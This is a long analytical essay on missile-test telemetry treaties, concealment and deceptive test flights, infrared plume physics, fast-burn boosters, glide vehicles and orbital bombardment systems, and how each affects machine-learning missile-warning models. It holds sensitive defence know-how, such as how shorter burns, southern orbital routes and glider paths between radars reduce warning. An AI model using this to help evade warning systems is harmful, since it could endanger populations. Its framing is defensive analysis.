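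In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an interviewee who opposed SALT II calls the encryption rule a "Catch 22". The criticism seems fair. The Americans could have proved that a scrambled channel impeded verification only by identifying the measurement they needed from it, which would have shown the Soviets which channels they had been reading.

The United States never ratified SALT II, but both governments said they would respect it. In January 1984 President Reagan formally accused the Soviets of breaking that commitment by encrypting telemetry. Moscow denied the accusation. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* also cited reports that the Soviets had jammed American satellites during missile tests. Heritage was campaigning for an anti-satellite weapon at the time, and such reports are weaker evidence than the encryption, which American receivers recorded directly.

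In those years Moscow and Washington also disagreed about how to classify the SS-25. Moscow called it a modernised SS-13, while Washington called it a new type, which SALT II would have banned. The maintainers of a signature library face the same choice whenever a country modifies a missile. If they file it as a variant, a model will be set up on the assumption that it resembles the older missile. Readable data on its mass and payload would help them classify it.

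### The START I exchange

START I, signed in July 1991, replaced the conditional rule with a broad one. According to the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from every flight test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam, or store the data in a capsule. The side conducting the test still chose what to measure.

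There were exceptions for up to 11 tests a year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* shows that they were narrow. Apart from a special allowance for the American Minuteman II, the owner could encapsulate warhead measurements only from the part of re-entry when hot, ionised air surrounds the warhead and interferes with radio. It could encrypt only data about the front section after it had separated, and only in tests of retired types and in up to two tests a year of one current type. It could never encrypt data on the rocket stages or the bus.

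Each side also had to hand over tapes within 65 days of a test. An earlier version of the protocol, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives 50 days. The tapes came with an acceleration profile, sampled at least five times a second and normally accurate to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. That accuracy would be hard to match by tracking the missile from outside. The side that ran the test had to name and explain only the measurements needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and warhead release. The tapes might also contain temperatures and pressures, but the recipient would have to work out which numbers those were.

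START I data were therefore good for modelling how a rocket flies but poor for modelling what a warhead looks like. There is no public evidence that either government used the tapes to build warning software, although the measurements would have served that purpose.

### New START and its expiry

START I expired in December 2009. New START, signed the following April, did not restrict new types of missile, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, making this point, but still welcomed the exchange of telemetry as a measure of openness.

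The two sides agreed to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the Department of Defense, a government could not encrypt data on launches it intended to consider for the exchange, but it could deny access to data on any other launch by any method. The exchange also excluded telemetry from warheads and any other objects the missile carried.

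The owner nominated launches beforehand, then chose the following year which of them to share, which gave it two chances to select. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reports that each side shared data on only one launch from 2012. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, predicted that Russia would share data on ageing missiles and keep data on its new ones private. The rules allowed this, though the outlet offered no proof that it happened. Such a sample would contain little information about the missiles a library most needs to add. Data on a January test could also be more than a year old when it arrived, because the two sides discussed each year's launches early in the next year and then had 60 days to deliver the data.

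New START entered into force in 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it once, for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and that June the United States said it would stop sending telemetry too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*. There is no public sign that anything has replaced the telemetry exchange. A separate 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least a day's notice of strategic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it. These notices help collectors get into position but contain no performance data.

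Encryption leaves features missing from a library entry. These gaps are not random, because an owner has most reason to hide its newest missiles. If engineers fill the gaps with averages from older missiles, they make a new missile look more familiar than it is.

### Flights out of view or below full range

A missile can also fly where few foreign sensors can follow it. Russia has repeatedly fired Topol intercontinental missiles about 2,000 kilometres from Kapustin Yar, near the Volga, to the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan. Infrared satellites can detect the burning engines, but the warhead comes down far from the American ships and radars that watch Kamchatka. Russia may have reasons besides concealment for using this route, since Sary Shagan is a missile defence range with its own instruments. The library then has no warhead measurements for the flight. If every sensor misses a test, the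 library has no record of it at all, and analysts may not know that it took place.

Shortened test flights also limit the range of data they provide. North Korea has tested its intercontinental missiles on steep, "lofted" paths that keep them from flying far beyond Japan. In November 2017 its Hwasong-15 climbed to about 4,500 kilometres and landed only about 950 kilometres away. David Wright, the physicist who had modelled the Taepodong-1, estimated that it could fly more than 13,000 kilometres on an ordinary path, though perhaps only with a light payload.

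The engines of a lofted missile may burn for their usual time, so the flight provides useful infrared data. But the missile turns less towards the horizontal, which changes the angle at which satellites view the plume, and its warhead falls back steeply. A model trained only on lofted flights has no examples of the long, shallow path of an attack. It might even learn that North Korean intercontinental missiles always go nearly straight up, as they have in tests but would not in a war.

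### Flights meant to mislead

Little public evidence shows that any country has deliberately flown a strategic missile on a false profile, and the nearest cases depend on disputed government claims. On 24 March 2022 North Korea launched a missile to a height of more than 6,000 kilometres and announced that it was the new Hwasong-17. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that it was a Hwasong-15, partly because shadows in the published film did not match the time of the launch. Japanese officials had described it as a new type.

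If the South Koreans were right, a lighter payload could account for the extra height. A stage with one tonne of structure, six tonnes of propellant and an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres per second adds 3.47 kilometres per second to a one-tonne payload. The same stage, with the same motor, adds 4.31 kilometres per second to a 300-kilogram payload. An analyst who assumed the heavier payload would overestimate the motor's performance, and one who also believed the announcement would label an old missile's plume as a new missile's.

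In 2018 Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, described a different method. He said Russia had flown a cruise missile, the 9M729, well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, allowed some tests from fixed launchers if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats argued that Russia had split the tests to disguise a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile broke the limit. Schneider (2026), in *The INF Treaty and New START*, alleges decades of Russian deceit over these treaties, but a government can deceive others about a missile's range without changing how the missile looks in flight. If Coats was right, the 9M729 flights were genuine but misleading about the missile's purpose.

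A staged test that deceives analysts puts a wrong label in the training data, which is worse than a missing label because nothing marks it as doubtful. But staging a flight uses up a missile and a place on the test schedule, and the testing country's own engineers learn less from it. A successful deception would not be publicly known, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that deception is rare.

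### Estimating what a test did not show

Analysts can begin with the missile's physical limits. Its dimensions, measured from photographs, limit how much propellant it can hold, and its burn time and tracked acceleration narrow the range of possible motors. Analysts can then calculate performance for every plausible payload instead of picking one. This method works poorly when the limits are wide, as they are for payloads, and it fails if the assumed design is wrong. For example, varying the payload in a two-stage model of the Taepodong-1 would not have predicted the rocket's third burn.

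They can also widen the uncertainty in the entry. Suppose the entry gives burn time a normal distribution with a mean of 180 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If the missile's next version burns for 210 seconds, the model will treat that reading as almost impossible. Tripling the standard deviation to 15 seconds makes the reading about three million times more likely under the entry. But it also cuts the probability density at 180 seconds to a third, so odds of 6 to 1 in favour of the missile at that burn time would fall to 2 to 1. Widening the uncertainty in burn time also doesn't help if the error is in another feature, such as the number of stages.

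Comparing sensors is the best way to catch a false announcement. If a country claims a new missile but the infrared record shows the old burn times, analysts should doubt the claim, even if the missile flew higher, because a lighter payload would explain the extra height. Comparing sensors cannot expose a flight that followed a misleading profile, because the satellites, radars and receivers would all record it correctly. Their agreement could make analysts more confident in the wrong conclusion. Analysts may also repeat the same error across sensors if they interpret all the data with the same assumed model of the missile.

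### Reasons to test in the open

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the country testing the missile. A nuclear deterrent works only if other governments believe it will work, and a visible test can help convince them. In September 2024, China warned several governments before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, after decades of testing over its own territory. Advance notice also makes it less likely that somebody will mistake a test for an attack. The Soviet Union accepted the START I exchange even though it opened almost all its missile tests to its main rival.

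Governments with these motives want to show that a missile works, which they can do without releasing full engineering data. A government can publish the launch and the splashdown while encrypting the data from the flight in between. It also has reason to exaggerate, as North Korea may have done in 2022. A library built mainly from public displays would then overstate range and reliability.

Owners also have more reason to conceal a missile's payload than its booster. The booster is hard to hide from infrared satellites, and the owner wants others to believe it is powerful, whereas the payload has to get past defences. Both treaty data exchanges reflected this difference, with generous data on the stages under START I and none from warheads under New START. A warning model is therefore likely to have better evidence for recognising a launch than for working out what the missile has released.

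## Preparing for boosters that burn faster or use other propellants

The burning booster is the hardest part of a missile to hide, but countries can still redesign it. A different propellant changes the infrared light from the exhaust, and a faster burn gives satellites less time to record the burn. Both changes are covariate shift for a model that only detects launches, but a model that identifies missile types may also need a new label.

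### What an infrared satellite measures

A rocket's exhaust appears as little more than a bright spot to a satellite 36,000 kilometres up. The satellite measures the spot's brightness and direction each time its sensor scans the area, and these measurements form a brightness curve and a track. Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, note that jet aircraft and ground fires also make bright spots, and that high horizontal speed distinguishes a missile from them.

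*Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), a study for the American Physical Society, explains why the plume's brightness rises and falls. Unburned hydrogen and carbon monoxide in the exhaust burn when they mix with air, and this afterburning makes the plume brightest at about 30 kilometres. Higher up there is too little oxygen, and the brightness drops steeply to a minimum between about 50 and 70 kilometres. It partly recovers as the rocket gains speed, then fades to the faint glow of gas expanding into near-vacuum. Stage changes add breaks to the brightness curve, and the next engine is usually smaller and dimmer.

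The curve therefore depends on altitude and speed as well as time. In the study's two solid-fuelled model missiles, the first stage drops away after 60 to 65 seconds, and the dim period runs from about 80 to 95 seconds. The liquid-fuelled model climbs more slowly and drops its first stage midway through its dim period, which runs from about 115 to 135 seconds.

### How propellants change the plume

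Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide emit mostly in two bands, at about 2.5 to 3.0 and 4 to 5 micrometres. Hot particles emit across the whole range, including the gap between the bands.

| Propellant | Main infrared emitters | Spectrum | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid with aluminium | Water vapour, carbon dioxide, aluminium oxide particles | Two bands with the gap partly filled | MX, Minuteman |
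| Storable liquid (hydrazine fuels) | Water vapour, carbon dioxide | Two distinct bands | SS-18, Hwasong-15 |
| Kerosene and oxygen | Water vapour, carbon dioxide, soot | Two bands with the gap partly filled | Space launchers |
| Methane and oxygen | Water vapour, carbon dioxide, little soot | Probably two distinct bands | Newer space launchers |

When they burn completely, methane and the storable fuel dimethylhydrazine both produce two molecules of water for each molecule of carbon dioxide, while kerosene produces about one. A sensor that compares the water and carbon dioxide bands might therefore have trouble telling a methane-fuelled space launcher from a missile that burns dimethylhydrazine, although differences in temperature and the nitrogen in the missile's exhaust would probably leave some contrast. Methane is a poor fuel for a missile that must stand ready for months, because it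 has to be kept at about −160°C to stay liquid.

Missiles with the same broad kind of fuel can also differ in their infrared signatures. Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *Infrared radiation signature of exhaust plume from solid propellants*, measured the plumes of three propellants from one chemical family and found that the propellant's energy content largely determined the radiation. *Infrared signature of NEPE, HTPB rocket plume under varying flight conditions* simulates two other solid propellants at different altitudes, speeds and motor sizes. The simulations in *Influence Of Participates On Infrared Emission From Tactical Rocket Exhausts* show that the amount of carbon soot affects the signature but the size of the soot particles does not. *Study on the Infrared Radiation Characteristics of the GOX/KERO Engine Plume* (2018) compares a calculation that includes soot with a test firing. Such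 studies identify the properties that affect a plume's signature, but they can't tell us how bright a particular foreign missile would be at 60 kilometres.

Defense Support Program satellites detect infrared light between 2.7 and 2.9 micrometres, where water vapour in the air absorbs strongly. This absorption hides most of the clutter near the ground, but it also hides the plume until the rocket has climbed to about 10 kilometres. In a single band, a large rocket with a dim exhaust can look the same as a small one with a bright exhaust. Adding a second band is the most direct way to notice a new propellant, because a model can then use the ratio of brightness between the two bands, in which the rocket's size roughly cancels out.

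Recognising the propellant still requires a library entry for it. In 2004 Barton and colleagues knew of no plume database for the countries whose future missiles they were studying, and they warned against extrapolating from American rockets.

### How long boosters burn

*Booster Characteristics*, a chapter in a 1984 background paper from the US Office of Technology Assessment, provides the standard comparison, using the MX, an American solid-fuelled missile, to represent a future Soviet one. The MX's three stages burn for 55, 55 and 60 seconds and burn out at altitudes of about 22, 82 and 200 kilometres. The liquid-fuelled SS-18 burns for about five minutes and burns out at 300 to 400 kilometres. Pentagon studies found that a booster about the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25% less payload.

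A missile must reach about 7.2 kilometres per second to fly 10,000 kilometres. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, reaching that speed in 170 seconds takes an average acceleration of 42 metres per second squared, about four times gravity. Reaching it in 50 seconds takes 144 metres per second squared, nearly 15 times gravity. A booster that accelerates that hard in thick air needs a stronger structure and more heat protection, and the extra weight reduces the payload it can carry.

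The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), which the society revised in February 2025, gives estimates for North Korean missiles.

| Booster | Propellant | Burn time | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-17 | Liquid | About 400 s | Estimate from photographs | American Physical Society |
| SS-18 | Liquid | About 300 s | Published figure | *Booster Characteristics* |
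| Hwasong-15 | Liquid | 289 s | Estimate | American Physical Society |
| MX | Solid | 170 s | Published figure | *Booster Characteristics* |
| Hwasong-18 | Solid | About 170 s | Estimate | American Physical Society |
| Faster solid missile | Solid | 130 s | Simulation | Barton and colleagues |
| Redesigned MX-size booster | Solid | Under 60 s | Design study | *Booster Characteristics* |
| Fast-burn Midgetman, a small one-warhead missile | Solid | 50 s | Design study | *Booster Characteristics* |

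A country can also shorten the burn without building a new booster. Lamb (2026), in the talk *The "Golden Dome"*, says that solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles typically burn for about 170 seconds, but that one launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150.

Published burn times give no sign that any country has fielded a true fast-burn booster, but they do not prove that none exists. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) puts the burn time of American and Russian solid-fuelled missiles at about three minutes and says that China's are probably similar. He cites the Pentagon studies only as evidence that engineers could design a sub-minute booster. The American Physical Society puts the burn time of current intercontinental missiles at three to five minutes. Infrared satellites would probably record any flight test of a fast-burn booster.

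The motive for building fast-burning boosters has become stronger since January 2025, when President Trump ordered a missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during boost. A shorter burn is one of the best ways to defeat those interceptors. Wright also mentions a report that Russia's new Yars-M replaces the final stage with a separate propulsion unit for each warhead. If the report is correct, satellites might record several faint late plumes, while a model trained on older missiles would have only examples with one.

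North Korea has already made a smaller change of this kind. In December 2022 it announced a ground test of a large solid-fuel motor, and four months later it first flew the Hwasong-18, whose burn is about 40% shorter than the Hwasong-15's. The announcement gave anyone maintaining a warning model that long to prepare. North Korea flew the missile three times in 2023, and even if a model had recognised all three flights, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 63%.

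### How many looks a short burn leaves

Suppose a sensor scans the launch area every 10 seconds and can first detect the plume 30 seconds after ignition. If the burn lasts T seconds, the average number of looks is

n = (T − 30) / 10.

A satellite gets 15 looks at a booster that burns for 180 seconds. For a 55-second burn, the average is 2.5 looks, because the satellite always gets two and sometimes gets a third, depending on scan timing.

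Published values can replace most of these assumptions. Barton and colleagues give 10 seconds between scans for the Defense Support Program, and calculate that their missiles reach 10 kilometres about 35 seconds after launch for solid fuel and 50 for liquid. No such figure is available for a fast-burn booster, but a rough one is easy to derive. If upward acceleration is constant, height grows with the square of time, so a rocket that burns out at height h after T seconds passes 10 kilometres at

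t = T √(10 km / h).

For the MX this gives 38 seconds, close to the figure for the solid-fuelled models. For the fast-burn Midgetman, which burns out at 80 kilometres, it gives 18 seconds. A fast-burning booster climbs into view sooner, which makes up for part of the lost time.

For comparison, Barton and colleagues analysed a hypothetical modern sensor that scans once a second and detects plumes from 7 kilometres. They chose a generic design because SBIRS performance data were not public.

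| Booster | Burn time | Looks, one every 10 s from 10 km | Looks, one every second from 7 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled model | 240 s | 19 | 195 |
| Solid-fuelled model | 170 s | 13 | 140 |
| Fast-burn Midgetman | 50 s | 3 | 35 |

These are minimum counts for one satellite with no cloud above the height where detection begins. Two satellites with the same view would double them.

### What a model loses

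Fewer looks provide less evidence about the type of missile. Suppose the looks are independent and the data from each are 1.5 times as likely under the correct type as under the closest alternative. Starting from even odds, 13 looks raise the odds of the correct type to 195 to 1, a probability of 99.5%, while three looks raise them only to 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

A fast burn also removes the later stages, which a model may have learned to use. The MX's first stage burns out after 55 seconds, at 22 kilometres. A fast-burn booster would burn out at about the same time, but at 80 kilometres or more and at full speed. A model that depends on timing could mistake this for a stage change and report that the rocket is still under power. It could also match the short burn to a short-range missile. That error would be worse, because operators might then treat an attack on the United States as a regional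 one. Speed and altitude clearly separate these cases, so designers should check that the model uses them as well as burn time.

A shorter burn reduces the accuracy of the target estimate most. A missile's range depends on its speed at burnout, and the last seconds of the burn add a lot of speed. Suppose two missiles accelerate at a constant rate to 7.2 kilometres per second, enough to fly about 10,000 kilometres, and are last observed 10 seconds before burnout. The one with a 170-second burn has by then reached 6.8 kilometres per second, enough for about 7,900 kilometres. The one with a 50-second burn has reached only 5.8, enough for about 4,700. The model has to estimate the speed each missile has yet to gain, and if it extrapolates from full-length burns, it could misplace the impact point by thousands of kilometres.

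Its estimate of the direction should remain more reliable. Barton and colleagues judged that three detections by the older satellites would be enough to confirm a solid-fuelled missile and to estimate its path accurately enough to aim an interceptor. A 50-second burn would allow exactly three.

Radar can later correct the range estimate by tracking the object after burnout. But the fast booster burns out two minutes earlier, so if the radars pick up the object at the usual time, operators will have to rely on the poorer estimate for two minutes longer.

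### Why warning is easier than interception

A detection model seems unlikely to miss a fast-burn launch entirely. A booster that burns the same amount of propellant in a third of the time releases heat three times as fast, so its plume should be brighter while it lasts. This is an inference from physics, and no public test confirms it. The model is more likely to misidentify the missile type or predict the wrong target.

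Most of the literature on fast-burn boosters concerns shooting them down, which is much more demanding than detecting them. According to the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the defence has to establish that the launch is hostile, work out the trajectory and get a weapon to the missile, all before the engines stop. Lamb estimates that an interceptor could not leave until 45 seconds after a solid-fuelled launch, and that the defence would usually need at least 30 seconds more to judge whether the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack path. The fast-burn Midgetman would have burned out 25 seconds before that judgement. Barton and colleagues considered interception practically impossible even against a missile that burned for 130 seconds.

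A warning system can issue its alert after the booster burns out, because the warhead still takes about half an hour to arrive. Kleppner and colleagues called the Defense Support Program inadequate for boost-phase defence, although its satellites had provided launch warning since 1970. Showing that a fast-burn missile would defeat interceptors therefore does little to show that it would escape detection.

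### Comparing the responses

Scanning every second would improve the data by raising the minimum number of looks at the fast-burn Midgetman from 3 to 35. The last look would also come within a second of burnout, which in the constant-acceleration example cuts the largest shortfall in estimated range from about 5,300 kilometres to about 800. Evidence about the missile's type would increase less than the number of looks, because looks a second apart share the same clouds and glare. Faster scanning also cannot supply the evidence that a missing stage would have provided. It may require new satellites, and engineers would have to retrain the model on data from the faster scans.

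Confirming launches after fewer looks would be cheaper but would produce more false alarms. Barton and colleagues cite a chance of about one in 10,000 that a sensor pixel 1.8 kilometres across produces a false spot in one scan against a difficult background. If such errors were independent, accepting two looks instead of three would make a false detection along any given track 10,000 times as likely. Real errors are not independent, since sunlight on a cloud can persist between scans, but requiring fewer looks would still increase false alarms.

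Training on shortened sequences needs no new hardware. The simplest method is to cut recordings of full-length burns at random points, so the model learns to classify from the first few observations. This prepares it for early classification but not for a fast-burn booster. For example, an MX recording cut at 55 seconds ends with the missile at an altitude of 22 kilometres, before it has gained most of its speed.

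Engineers could also speed up a 170-second recording so that it lasts 50 seconds. The track would be closer to that of a fast booster, but the brightness would be wrong, because afterburning depends on altitude, speed and how fast the propellant burns. A physical simulation can change all of these together. The simulation needs an assumed booster design, and the figures from 1984 are a reasonable starting point if engineers vary the burn time, burnout height and number of stages widely around them.

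A classifier can also report high uncertainty early in the flight. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes earlier work by Bartusiak and colleagues, who identified glide and re-entry vehicles from segments of their trajectories and did so more accurately as time since liftoff increased. Classifying boosters is a different problem, but accuracy is likely to follow the same pattern, which a single figure for complete flights would hide.

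*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) offers one way to carry early uncertainty forward. Its classifier sorts aircraft into eight types from successive short windows of sensor data, and combines the belief from each window with that from all the earlier ones. In evidential reasoning, a classifier can leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing all of it among the types. Suppose each look at a missile commits 30% of belief to "intercontinental" and leaves 70% open. If no look contradicts another, the belief after n looks is

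1 − 0.7ⁿ.

After three looks the belief is 66%, with 34% still undecided, and after 13 it is 99%. The method treats the looks as independent, so it will overstate the belief if they share an error. It also adds no information, but it could let operators receive "large missile heading north, type undetermined" instead of a confident wrong type, and wait for radar to identify the type.

Shortened training sequences and early uncertainty estimates work best together, and engineers could add both without waiting for new satellites. They should then check the reported probabilities separately for each number of looks. When a model reports an 80% probability, it may be right 80% of the time after 13 looks but much less often after three. Engineers can test for this on existing missiles by shortening recordings of real launches, but for a fast-burn booster they would have to rely on simulation until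 someone flies one.

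## Preparing for glide vehicles and orbital weapons

Hypersonic glide vehicles and fractional orbital bombardment systems (FOBS) both launch on large rockets, so infrared satellites should detect their boost plumes much as they detect those of other missiles. Predicting where they will land is harder. Software written for ballistic missiles uses the missile's position and velocity when its engines stop to calculate where the warhead will land. But a glide vehicle can steer away from the calculated point, and a FOBS goes into orbit, so it has no impact point until it brakes.

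### How a glide vehicle flies

Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated an intercontinental glider based on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. Cameron Tracy worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that supports arms control, and David Wright is the physicist who modelled the Taepodong-1. The flight has six phases:

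1. The rocket accelerates the vehicle and drops away.
2. The vehicle coasts above the atmosphere under gravity alone.
3. It re-enters the upper atmosphere at about 7 kilometres per second.
4. It uses lift to pull out of its fall. Ten minutes after launch, it levels off at a height of 49 kilometres, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site.
5. It glides. Drag slows it, and as it slows it sinks into denser air, which can still hold it up. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres.
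6. It rolls upside down, so that lift pulls it towards the ground, and dives at the target.

While the vehicle coasts, a model can predict its path from its position and velocity, as it can for a ballistic warhead. After re-entry, the path also depends on how the vehicle rolls, because rolling turns part of its lift sideways.

How much a glide vehicle's manoeuvring matters depends on how far ahead the defender needs to predict its path. *Analysis of signal-to-noise ratio for space-based infrared detection of intercontinental glide vehicles*, a Chinese paper, rejects the common claim that the path is hard to predict, and puts the glider's average sideways acceleration at only about 0.15 g, or 1.5 metres per second squared. At a constant acceleration a, the sideways shift after t seconds is ½at², which comes to 2.6 kilometres after one minute and 265 kilometres after ten. The paper's conclusion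 is therefore reasonable for an interceptor crew, who need to know where the glider will be soon, but it doesn't hold for attack characterization, because operators want to know the target while the glider is still ten or twenty minutes away.

Recognising that an object is gliding should be much easier. At 6 kilometres per second, a glider following the curve of the Earth needs lift equal to about 42% of its weight, or an upward acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. An object without lift would drop 1.8 kilometres below the glider's path in 30 seconds. Tracy and Wright cite an estimate by Barton and colleagues that a modern infrared system could fix a source's position to within 300 metres. Thirty seconds of good tracking might therefore be enough to recognise a glider, if the satellites can see it.

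### How an orbital weapon flies

*China's New Hypersonic Capability*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) flies. Two rocket stages put the warhead into a low orbit, where it coasts and turns to face the right way. A braking rocket then slows it so that it falls out of orbit, normally before completing one revolution. The Soviet Union fielded such a weapon, the R-36O, in 1969. It was probably less accurate than an ordinary intercontinental missile, with a smaller warhead, but it suited a surprise attack on soft targets such as bomber bases and command centres.

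The R-36O could reach the United States over the South Pole. Bugos (2021), in *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*, explains that this route would avoid the Arctic, where American early-warning radars are concentrated. If a model were trained only on attacks from the north, its training data would include many satellites coming from the direction of Antarctica but no warheads.

The launch is also ambiguous. An object in orbit at 150 kilometres travels at 7.8 kilometres per second, only slightly faster than the 7.2 a missile needs to travel 10,000 kilometres. That difference moves the rocket from the class "ballistic missile" to the class "space launch", for which a model will have thousands of harmless examples.

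The weapon may look like a satellite until it fires a rocket to brake, and this burn can be small. If the rocket slows the warhead by 500 metres per second at an altitude of 150 kilometres, the warhead will land about 3,700 kilometres further on, eight and a half minutes later (ignoring air resistance). This rocket could be far smaller than the booster, and its plume much fainter. There is no public information on whether current satellites would detect the burn.

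The southern route is slower for the attacker. Beijing and Washington are about 11,000 kilometres apart by the northern route and 29,000 by the southern one, so at orbital speed the flight takes about an hour instead of 24 minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the launch at the start of that hour, so the defender could have more warning of a southern FOBS than of an ordinary missile. But if a model classifies the launch as a satellite launch, the defender loses most of that hour.

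### How far a radar can see

A radar at sea level cannot see an object below its horizon. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and h is the object's height, the longest line of sight is

d = √(2Rh + h²).

This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the line just touches the ground and meets the Earth's radius there at a right angle. The formula ignores refraction, the slight bending of radio waves by the air, which lets a real radar detect objects a little further away. Dividing the distance by the object's speed gives the warning time for a radar beside the target.

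| Object | Height | Line of sight | Speed | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead | 1,200 km | 4,090 km | 6.1 km/s on average | 11 min |
| FOBS warhead in orbit | 150 km | 1,390 km | 7.8 km/s | 3.0 min |
| Glider early in its glide | 50 km | 800 km | 6 km/s | 2.2 min |
| Glider late in its glide | 37 km | 690 km | 3.5 km/s | 3.3 min |

The ballistic warhead's speed is its average over the lowest-energy 10,000-kilometre path. The FOBS figure is too high, because a warhead nearing its target would already have braked and begun to descend. With the 500-metre-per-second burn described above, it would cross the horizon at an altitude of about 60 kilometres, leaving only two minutes of warning.

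Radars placed well forward of the target, such as those in Greenland and Alaska, give earlier warning, but only if the weapon passes close enough. One radar can see a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres over about a twentieth of the area in which it can see a warhead at 1,200 kilometres. An attacker who knows where the radars are could steer a glider between them. According to the *Written Statement of Ms. Andrea Yaffe* (Yaffe, 2025), a Pentagon submission to the Senate, China designed the gliders on its DF-17 and DF-27 missiles to evade early-warning radars.

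Like a glider, a ballistic missile can shorten radar warning by flying lower, on a flattened path called a depressed trajectory. Tracy and Wright calculated that over intercontinental distances, a missile on this path would arrive sooner than a glider launched on the same rocket, and that the glider would be only modestly faster than a ballistic missile on an ordinary high arc.

Late radar detection can also mislead a model that combines infrared and radar reports. In its training data, a real missile attack would appear first on the satellites and then on the radars, so the model will learn to treat the lack of a radar detection as a sign of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that an infrared report is equally likely to be a real attack or a false alarm, and that the radars find nothing in 1% of real ballistic attacks and 99% of false alarms. If the radars find nothing, the probability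 of an attack falls from 50% to 1%. But if there is a 10% chance that a real attack would consist of gliders, which the radars would miss at that stage 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 9%. The designers have to build in this allowance for gliders themselves, because the record contains no glider attacks from which a model could learn it.

### The dispute over how bright a glider is

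If radars detect a glider so late, the defender depends on infrared satellites to track it after its booster burns out. Air friction heats a glider's surface to well over 1,000 kelvin, whereas a warhead coasting through space usually stays below 300 kelvin. The public dispute is over whether the glider's surface is bright enough for existing American satellites to track.

Tracy and Wright estimated the heating with formulas earlier researchers had fitted to data. They calculated the surface temperature by assuming that the surface radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it, then used Planck's law to convert that temperature into infrared brightness as seen from directly above. They expressed brightness in kilowatts per steradian (kW/sr), the power emitted in a given direction per unit of solid angle.

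They then compared the result with two detection thresholds. For the older Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, they used 20 kW/sr, an estimate based on detections of Iraqi Scud missiles in 1990 and 1991. For the newer SBIRS satellites, they used 6 kW/sr over a wider band, based on a generic sensor that Barton and colleagues analysed in 2004. With these thresholds, a glider starting at 6 kilometres per second would stay visible to DSP for 19 minutes, while it covered about three-quarters of its maximum range. SBIRS would lose it only when it slowed to 1.6 kilometres per second, near the end of the flight.

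The study met immediate opposition. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the Pentagon's director of hypersonics research and several independent experts thought it overlooked real advantages of hypersonic weapons. The Defense News commentary *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) objected that the study dealt only with long-range gliders, which are only part of the American programmes.

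The most detailed criticism came from two aerospace engineers, Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*. They divided the air around the same glider shape into 15.4 million cells and solved the equations for the flow, including the chemical reactions in the hot air. They identified three errors.

Tracy and Wright used the wrong angle of attack, which is the angle at which the glider meets the oncoming air. Candler and Leyva worked backwards from Tracy and Wright's surface temperatures and inferred an angle of 5.5 degrees. At that angle the glider's lift would be only 0.40 times its drag, instead of the 2.6 times that Tracy and Wright assumed, and it could not stay level. The best angle is 14 degrees, which turns the upper surface away from the airflow and keeps it cooler.

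The heat-transfer formula also gave temperatures that were too high. Its developers based the turbulent-flow version on two Space Shuttle cases, both at less than half the glider's speed, and Candler and Leyva expected the flow over the upper surface to be smooth rather than turbulent. Finally, Tracy and Wright's glider had too little drag for its mass. With the corrected value, it would fly at 57 kilometres instead of 50, where the thinner air would heat it less.

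| Calculation for a glider at 6 km/s | Height | Brightness in the DSP band (threshold 20 kW/sr) | Brightness in the SBIRS band (threshold 6 kW/sr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 49.7 km | 43 kW/sr | 370 kW/sr |
| Candler and Leyva, same height | 49.7 km | 4.90 kW/sr | 29.0 kW/sr |
| Candler and Leyva, corrected height | 57.1 km | 2.95 kW/sr | 22.1 kW/sr |

The corrections cut the glider's estimated brightness by a factor of about 15, to well below the DSP threshold but still more than three times the SBIRS threshold.

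Tracy and Wright (2023) published a reply under the same title. They welcomed the new aerodynamic data and stressed that Candler and Leyva had confirmed their main conclusion, that satellites now in orbit could see a fast glider. They said they had set the angle of attack to zero, not 5.5 degrees. When they reran their model at 5.5 degrees with the formula for smooth flow, they got 91 kW/sr in the SBIRS band, fairly close to the roughly 120 kW/sr Candler and Leyva had calculated for the same conditions.

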